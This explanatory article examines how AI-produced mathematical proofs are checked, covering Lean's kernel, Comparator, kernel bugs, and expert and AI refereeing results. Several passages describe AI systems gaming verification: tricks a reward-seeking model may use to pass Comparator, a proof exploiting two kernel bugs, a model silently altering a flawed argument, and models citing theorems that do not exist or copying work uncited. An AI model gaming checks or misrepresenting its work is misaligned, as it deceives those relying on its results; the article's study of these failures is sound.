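One earlier paper is enough to show that a claim is old, but a search could show that it is new only by covering everything ever written, including unindexed journals, untranslated papers and undigitized theses. For an AI's output, the search would also have to cover the training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

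Showing that a claim is new would also require a settled meaning of "the same claim". Liu and colleagues had two annotators classify 100 disputes in which a reviewer seemed to say that a paper's contribution already existed. The annotators agreed on the type of dispute, such as a duplicate, a substantial overlap or a small increment, in only 52 cases. In mathematics, a published theorem can also imply a result even though nobody has applied it to that problem, as with problem 515, and working out whether it does can itself be research.

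A failed search is still some evidence that a result is new. After the Erdős episode, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting reports of searches in which AI models had found no solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate". Suppose there is a 30% chance that a solution to some problem already exists in print, and a search would find it 80% of the time. After one failed search, the chance falls to about 8%. A second, independent failed search would bring it below 2%, but if both searches use the same databases and miss the same German paper, it stays near 8%. The 80% is made up for this example, and nobody knows the real figure for the Erdős problems, because measuring it would require a list of the solutions that the searches missed.

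## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

A proof can confirm a new theorem when a literature search cannot, because it needs only axioms and rules of logic. A *formal proof* spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it. Writing one used to take enormous effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI systems became able to translate long proofs into formal ones themselves, which is called *autoformalization*. Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

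### How Lean checks a proof

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. Naskrecki, in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, gives a one-line example:

`theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide`

The statement is "2 + 2 = 4", and the proof follows ":=". Here we use a *tactic*, a small program that builds the proof.

Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", one writes a function that takes a pair and swaps its parts. If the writer forgets the swap, the function returns an object of the wrong type and Lean reports an error.

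The *kernel* is the part of Lean that makes this final check. It examines only the finished object, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a tactic or an AI model produced it. A mistake in a tactic normally leads to a rejected proof, but a mistake in the kernel can let a false theorem through. Lean's developers therefore keep the kernel small, and other programmers have written independent kernels, such as nanoda. According to a presentation on Lean's website (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

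Every proof also rests on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes related objects equal once a mathematician has decided to treat them as the same, such as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection without a rule for picking it. Lean also lets a writer put "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms behind a theorem will see the gap.

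Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that, by Hales's count, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

### Four questions

Xena poses four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean":

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another one?
4. Is the proof valid?

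No program can fully check whether a formal statement matches the original claim, because the claim is in human language. The misstated Fermat theorem, which is false because it allows zero, compiles without errors, so someone who knows Lean has to notice the mistake. That takes a moment for a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of code. Xena describes a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines. Those lines include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

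According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A mistake in a definition often makes a theorem false, so no valid proof exists. But this reasoning works only for mistakes that make a statement too strong. If a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, Fermat's own seventeenth-century argument would prove it.

The claim can also be ambiguous before anyone translates it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, which can be defined in several ways. An AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

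Compiling is simpler but can take a lot of memory. The machine Anthropic lent for its Fermat proof had 500 gigabytes. Compiling can also be risky, since Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, including ones that delete files. Xena's author therefore ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer.

Lean's *Comparator* addresses the last two questions. Someone who wants a proof writes a "challenge" file with the statement and "sorry" in place of the proof. The submitter supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a full proof. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox and checks that the statements, and all the definitions behind them, are identical. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and rechecks it from scratch with the kernel.

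These precautions are needed because a model rewarded for accepted proofs may find a way to get a submission accepted without proving the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom list several tricks that Comparator blocks, including redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivially true, tampering with the verdict during compilation, and switching on an option that skips the kernel.

Comparator's guarantee still depends on a correct kernel, a secure sandbox and a trustworthy challenge file. It also has a loophole when the challenge leaves a blank for the solver to fill. Suppose the challenge is to complete "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___" with "true" or "false". A solver can instead write "the Riemann hypothesis is true" in the blank and prove the result in one step. The tool's documentation therefore requires a further check of such answers, by a person if necessary.

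### OpenAI's October release

About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, though for roughly 38 results that code does not state the main theorem. Xena describes one of these papers, which claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main result in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Xena calls that "already an impressive achievement", but the rest of the claim depends on the paper's prose proof.

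In other cases the code covers the central result but not everything that follows from it. One paper constructs a counterexample to Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture: an algebraic system containing a and b such that ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1. An earlier theorem of Elek and Szabó implies that the group behind the example is not *sofic*, which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the Lean statement omits this consequence. A reader who relies on it has to trust Elek and Szabó's theorem as well as the Lean proof.

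The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also make the broader claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

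Authors can make these limits easy to see. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) lists what its Lean theorem leaves out. Lean did not check that the group is torsion-free (no element except the identity gives the identity when repeatedly multiplied by itself), and the theorem's relevance to another of Kaplansky's conjectures depends on that property.

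The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that Lean works. Retraction Watch traced all three withdrawals to one sign error, and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have occurred in papers without it even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean's kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow. Xena says that for many of the papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions, but sees no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

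### A false proof that passed two kernels

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

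The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), who created Lean and leads its development, explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new kinds of objects, and the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A proof could put something meaningless in that part and derive a contradiction. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), proofs that exploited the bug could pass even Comparator, which relies on the same kernel.

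Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developer had fixed that bug about a week earlier, and the false proof passed the older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

The proof combined a bug in each kernel. The part that Lean's kernel ignored held exactly what the old nanoda would accept. So even if each kernel accepted only one in a thousand false proofs, we couldn't conclude that only one in a million would pass both, because that calculation assumes their errors are independent. A system that keeps searching until both kernels accept will find such a combination if there is one within its reach. A second kernel still makes the search harder, since a false proof then needs two bugs.

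Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's design puts too much into the kernel. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to such a case. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one that he found. Because Selsam was deliberately looking for mistakes, this shows that a second kernel can help, but not how often it has helped in ordinary use.

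The hunt for kernel bugs continued in August, but Lean also had a weakness outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts parts of a text, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code. A checkmark on a screen is therefore weaker evidence than a fresh run through several kernels.

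In October the developers made such runs easier with a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. A bug like the one in July would have made the proof impossible to complete.

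Con-leche's consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on the official Lean kernel, which has a history of bugs, to have checked it correctly. The programs that translate con-leche into machine instructions could also contain errors. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To go unnoticed, an error would now have to affect two different compilers in the same way.

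These measures leave some assumptions in place. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so mathematicians have to take some axioms on trust, whether they check a proof by computer or write it on paper.

### The paper beside the Lean proof

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying prose proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

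p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression equals −1, while p(0) = 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This is useful to someone who wants the theorem, but a student who wanted to know whether the original argument worked would have got the wrong impression.

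Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, without checking that the code matches the prose proof. If the prose proof is wrong, the model can only get Lean to accept the code by proving the theorem a different way.

Their main example is a result that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a description of the Lean code, the equations can lack a solution that stays smooth for all later times, even when the fluid starts in a smooth state and the external force is smooth. Researchers already treated Lean verification as a condition for announcing such results. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, released three results with Lean proofs and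 held back another because its Lean verification had not finished.

Bastounis and colleagues found that some steps in OpenAI's paper differ from the corresponding Lean code. One lemma undoes a derivative and then bounds the first m derivatives of the result. The paper claims this requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the Lean version requires m + 5.

Both versions split the function into waves, labelled by pairs k of whole numbers. Each derivative we can bound shrinks the waves by a factor of about |k|. Each derivative wanted in the result uses up one such factor, and undoing the derivative uses up one more. In the paper, this leaves (m + 4) − m − 1 = 3 factors, so the terms to be summed have size 1/|k|³. The Lean version uses a bound on one more derivative, so its terms have size 1/|k|⁴. In two dimensions, the number of waves at distance r from zero grows like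 r, so the paper's sum behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. By this count the paper's stronger estimate is also correct, but Lean did not check it. The extra derivative in the Lean version does not weaken the final theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

In another place, OpenAI's paper bounds the effect of pressure by one quantity, while the Lean code uses a different method and obtains a bound that also involves a second quantity. Each bound is a step toward showing that two solutions are the same. Bastounis and colleagues want the paper's prose to go through the same peer review as any other proof, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

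Despite their argument, the formal theorem stands if its statement is right. They accept this, agreeing that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct". OpenAI described its code as formalizing the papers' "results", which does not imply that every lemma follows the text. Despite the mismatch, the formal theorem is enough for a reader who wants to know whether fluids can break down in this way, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives needs to check the paper.

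Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Mathematical text may refer to things that are well defined only under certain conditions. For example, "the number of steps this program takes before it stops" has a meaning only if the program stops, and no algorithm can determine whether it does for every program. They prove that resolving such ambiguities can be arbitrarily harder than that. Like the theorems on inevitable fabrication, this result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translation fails for ordinary papers.

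### Checking the written argument itself

Some systems are designed to keep the Lean proof close to the prose. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes one for Euclid's geometry. The system requires the formal proof to meet five conditions of faithfulness, and it has exposed errors in arguments by people and by AI. But a person or a language model still has to certify that the translation is faithful, and the five conditions don't capture everything an author may have meant. *FaithSieve* (2026) checks each step of the prose separately and counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if the result addresses that step and states it faithfully.

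*LeanSide* (2026) measured how well such checking works on 137 prose proofs from user studies, which experts also graded. The system rarely passed a flawed proof, but it accepted only 73% of the 56 proofs that the experts judged fully correct. It marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. A correct proof can fail because the translation goes wrong or because Lean needs more detail than a human reader does.

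Translation can also reveal that a published claim is false. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports running its system on its authors' own papers. In one on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results in Lean and refuted two that could not be fixed with a small repair, though neither was a main result. It neither proved nor refuted the other seven. When a system fails to find a formal proof, the claim may be false, or the system may not be good enough to prove it.

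### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Lean code does not always settle a dispute. In the 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that, for a certain class of infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. A counterexample would be two different groups in this class with the same algebra. *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* (2026) presents such a pair, and says that a construction by OpenAI yields infinitely many groups that share one algebra.

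Another paper calls OpenAI's disproof invalid. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon in September, reports two independent failures found by tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code. The paper says that both objections have been formalized in Lean with "zero errors and zero sorry", and that the conjecture remains open.

If Lean is consistent, it cannot contain valid proofs of both a statement and its negation. So if both sides' code compiles and passes the kernels, at least one side has proved something other than what it describes. "Zero errors" means that the code compiles, not that the formal statement matches its description. Putting both sides' code into one file would test the conflict directly. If the two results contradict each other about the same groups, a short further proof would derive a contradiction that every kernel could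 check. If they don't, the objection concerns a different statement.

The published mathematics currently favors the counterexample, because specialists can follow the first paper's argument without relying on OpenAI's code. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of Lean projects, also lists a "conditional formalization" of the counterexample, which assumes some results instead of proving them. Anyone who relies on the formalization has to check that those assumptions are established theorems.

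### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. This is much stronger than OpenAI's October result, which showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read.

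A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Xena's questions. The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are known zeros that the hypothesis does not cover. Excluding 1 makes no difference, because zeta is not zero there. Zeta is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a nonzero value.

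Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, then checked the export. The export contains no program that could run during the check, so hidden code in the source files could not interfere with the check. That matters because the project used Lean 4.33.1, which has the bug that Trail of Bits had exploited.

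*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they ran. The source has 175,187 files, and the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it. The newer version could handle that definition.

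The release also proves a similar statement for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge's release supplies its own wording for these statements, which had not had the same scrutiny as Mathlib's. Some of these functions have zeros with a real part of 0, and two of the statements exclude them by requiring the real part to be greater than 0. If the requirement had been "at least 0", the statements would have been false and no proof could have passed. A condition that excluded too many zeros would have been more dangerous, because the weaker theorem might still have been provable, and only a reader who knows the mathematics can rule out that kind of error.

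The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians come to understand a proof by doubting it and working through it. The comparison with authority is only partly fair, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But knowing that a computer accepted seventeen million lines doesn't help a person understand why the zeros lie where they do.

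### Sixty-eight open problems

The Riemann proof is a single success, so it does not show how often AI systems fail. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose a set of test problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. Fifty of the statements came from a public library. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that each translation was faithful to the original.

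Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Comparator checked every submission, so both successes are proofs. If GPT-6 Astra had submitted a wrong prose proof for each of the other 66 conjectures, a referee who accepted 5% of wrong proofs would have approved about three of them, more than the two correct proofs.

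Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced nothing that Comparator accepted. With a sound verifier, extra attempts cost money but don't fill the list of results with errors.

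The low score may understate what the models can do. A model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses published results that Mathlib lacks. It would have to prove those results in Lean first, which might take more work than formalizing the new argument itself. With this kind of verifier, missing real discoveries is a bigger problem than accepting false ones.

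The formal theorem can also be less informative than the proof behind it. Problem 74 asks about networks that can almost be colored with two colors so that neighboring points always differ. The Lean theorem shows only that some slowly growing limit on the exceptions guarantees a coloring with three colors. Adamczewski and Bloom say the argument appears to give an explicit limit of about log n / log log n exceptions among n points, but Lean did not check this limit.

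Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that no such fraction exists. Its proof used matrices. To understand it, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices, regular grids of points, which he found more natural. Lean had already confirmed that the result was correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" it or the other four.

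## How often do human and AI referees catch a wrong proof?

Mathematicians still write most of their proofs only in prose, which Lean can't check, so a reader has to judge whether each step holds. A reader can notice that a valid proof answers the wrong question, but can also accept a false step that looks routine. Two projects in 2026 had experts grade enough AI-written proofs to give some idea of how often that happens.

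### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an AI agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. As *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it, the agent writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them. In January, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported running the system on 700 problems marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's database. The AI verifier passed 212 candidate solutions, and experts graded 200 of them:

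| Experts' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the problem as intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Someone who had trusted the AI verifier would have believed two wrong proofs for every correct one.

The experts read only the proofs that had passed, so nobody knows how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. The counts do give a lower bound on its false-positive rate. If all 488 discarded attempts were wrong, there were at least 625 wrong attempts, and the verifier accepted 137 of them, or 22%. If some of the discarded attempts were correct, or if the system produced no proof for some problems, there were fewer wrong proofs to reject and the true rate was higher.

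The 50 solutions in the middle row have valid arguments, but they settle a reading of the problem that Erdős would not have cared about. On Lean Zulip (2026), a chat forum for Lean users, Joseph Myers commented that having AI systems formalize their own work could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 technically correct ones, but would do much less to show whether the proved statements were interesting. A mathematician who understood the purpose of the question still had to judge that.

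It is also unclear how many of the 13 were new. The abstract of the February version counts five as apparently new and eight as already solved in the literature, after Feng and colleagues moved Problem 935 to the category "independent rediscovery". The breakdown in the paper's results lists four as new and nine as known, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also credits Aletheia with four. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without crediting it.

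Experts had to grade about 15 solutions for each one that was correct as intended, which is the most relevant figure here for anyone planning to check AI output. The 13 out of 700 is not the system's success rate at proving things, because some of the 13 already had published solutions and the discarded attempts may have included correct ones. The experiment's proof-writing results are already out of date. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's October release solved many of the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, but this doesn't show whether AI checking has improved as fast.

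### First Proof

First Proof is a project run by research mathematicians. They collect problems that somebody has solved but not published, so the referees already know the answer and an AI system can't look it up. The project ran three batches of ten problems each in 2026.

In February the organisers posted the problems and gave everyone a week. They did not enforce any rules for taking part or grade the results, leaving participants to argue about correctness in an online chat. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models, with mathematicians checking the work. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* calls the company's effort "a fast sprint". OpenAI's staff had the model go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify its proofs, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI judged one of the proofs likely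 to be correct but later found that it was wrong, so its checks had missed the error.

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, expert reviewers eventually judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers found some of the solutions in that batch nearly impossible to vet.

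*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper test, in which the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human input and a limit of 24 hours. The people who wrote the ten problems had already tried them on April's leading models, none of which solved any. One of the four systems tested was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times and have them criticise and revise drafts. One harness lost an answer to a server error, which left 39 solutions.

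Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the solutions. Each solution had an animal name, such as "Ocelot", to hide which system had written it. Two or three specialists read each one and graded it as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. When referees couldn't decide between minor and major revisions, the editors told them to choose minor if a specialist could obviously fix the error, so that nobody would need to read the correction.

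Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, with five essentially flawless and 12 needing minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. ProofCouncil, a harness by a team led from Zurich, passed on six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed on five each, and a harness from Princeton, whose run had technical faults, passed on one.

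A pass meant little more than that the mathematics was right. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent proof by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and with his labels for the points. Two of the three never cited his paper. The editors said that a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately if a human author had submitted it.

For the third batch, in October, First Proof changed the scoring. Thirty reviewers marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) sets out, and wrong answers now cost points. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, give the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. The results were:

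| System | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | – |
| MerLean | 4 | – |
| Siege | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | – |

ProofCouncil and MerLean both use GPT-6 Astra. Siege is Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize runs on Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

If declining to answer scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a half. Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Five answers are too few to conclude much from, but declining half the problems evidently didn't guarantee that Siege's remaining answers were reliable.

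First Proof (2026) also found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. It reports that both systems solved two more problems than in June. This is true for ProofCouncil only if the answer lost to the server error counts as solved, because the June referees passed six of its solutions.

It is tempting to add the three batches together and get a success rate out of 30 problems. But they did not measure the same thing:

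| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Not controlled | None | None |
| Who judged | Informal discussion | Blind referees, four grades | Blind referees, numerical scores |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | No | No | Yes |

The organisers also screened the June problems against the models available at the time, so the ten research problems varied in difficulty between batches. In February a company could enter an unreleased model and choose which attempt to show, while in June and October each public system had one attempt.

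### Where the wrong proofs went wrong

The editors' summaries from June show how referees catch errors. A few errors were easy to catch. One of the Princeton harness's solutions stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee imagined enlarging both shapes in the problem by a factor of c. One side of each inequality then grows by a factor of c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. Two other solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. A referee who knows the answer can dismiss such a solution quickly, but on an open problem no referee knows it.

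Citations hid many of the other errors. In at least eight of the 22 solutions that failed, the crucial step relied on a paper that didn't contain the claimed result or didn't apply, or the solution didn't explain how to use it. In the most blatant case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a geometry problem by Larry Guth. It quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a real paper by Guth that contains no such theorem, and deduced the answer in a line or two. All three referees caught this.

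ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler error in a problem on random processes. It needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, but it cited a result that gives the property from almost every starting point, which allows a set of exceptions with probability zero. The two statements differ only by the word "almost", but that difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-specialist would have had trouble finding the error.

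Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions generally covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hard ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". This makes it risky for a referee to judge a long proof by a few randomly sampled steps, which will mostly be routine.

Several of the rejected solutions were openly presented as partial. One, on Guth's problem, made some real progress and included a clear statement that it had not reached the main result. A referee can deal with that kind of answer much faster than with a proof that looks complete but has a gap.

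### AI graders

Experts need two days to grade 39 solutions, so an obvious alternative is to have models grade them. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI graders' scores for university-level proofs with those of PhD-level experts, who used a six-step scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1). The AI graders inflated the scores. Inflation does damage when a wrong proof gains more than a correct one. If every score rose equally, one could raise the pass mark to match.

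An AI grader's verdict on a flawed proof can depend heavily on its instructions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a competition solution to which a human gave 1 point out of 7. An AI grader marked it 16 times under each of two sets of instructions, averaging 2.94 points under the first set and giving 7 every time under the second. The solution argued that a sequence of points couldn't continue forever because the square of a certain distance fell by at least 1 at every step. Under the first set, the grader wrote that the solution asserted this inequality without deriving it, but under the second it called the same passage "clear and valid".

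This was one case, chosen because it was striking, but it shows that a grader, too, can make the same error every time.

Some systems nevertheless rely on repeated checks, with a much stricter rule than a majority vote. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trains a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad and has it read each of its own proofs 64 times. In one set-up, the system accepts a proof only if at least 60 readings return a usable score and all the usable scores are passes. If each reading independently had a 90% chance of passing a wrong proof, the proof would get through 60 readings only about 0.2% of the time. But a correct proof with a 99% chance of passing each reading would be rejected almost half the time. And a flaw that fools the model every time, like the one in the olympiad solution, would still get through all 60.

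Using different models should help, provided that they all return a verdict. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search in which verifiers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each voted on a proposed proof. The proof was wrong, and the log showed three rejections. The Google and OpenAI models had found real faults in it. The Anthropic model had returned a technical error, which the program stored as a "no". The error did no harm here, but a verifier that crashed on every proof would appear in such a log to catch every wrong one, and it would also veto every correct one.

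Systems tend to score higher when graded by their own verifier than by human referees. Jiang and colleagues built a research system called Ansatz, whose verifier accepted complete solutions to nine of June's ten First Proof problems. One of the nine was Guth's, on which none of the four official systems had made substantial progress. The referees passed the best official system's solutions to six problems. Ansatz may well be better, since it can search for longer, but Jiang and colleagues say that the verifier's outcomes differ from expert validation, and a second review found disagreements with the first.

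Answering these questions requires proofs that people have already graded, which are scarce. A study of "pseudo-formalization", a halfway stage between prose and a formal proof, used 16 refereed proofs, 13 of them flawed. A grader that rejected every proof would be right about 81% of the time. Three sound proofs are also too few to estimate reliably how often a grader rejects correct work. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) adds to the supply by releasing human evaluations of its submissions alongside evaluations by three AI models.

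Larger samples are only available outside mathematics. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 recent articles from journals such as Nature, Science and Cell. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews, with rates ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Some of these harsh reviews may have been deserved, since published articles do contain mistakes. Hamroun then planted a methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws, depending on the model. Mathematical proofs may be easier to judge than clinical studies, because everything needed is supposed to be on the page. But the models differed too much for any one figure to represent "AI referees".

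### Disagreement and cost

So far, human verdicts have been treated as correct and used to measure the machines. Neither the Erdős study nor First Proof planted errors for its human referees to find, so there is no human catch rate to compare with the models'. The available evidence is about how often human referees disagree.

In the Erdős study, the graders split four to one over one proof. A journal that asked only one of the five, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-five chance of getting the minority view. Aletheia's six solutions in First Proof's February batch passed by majority, which is a weaker standard than unanimity.

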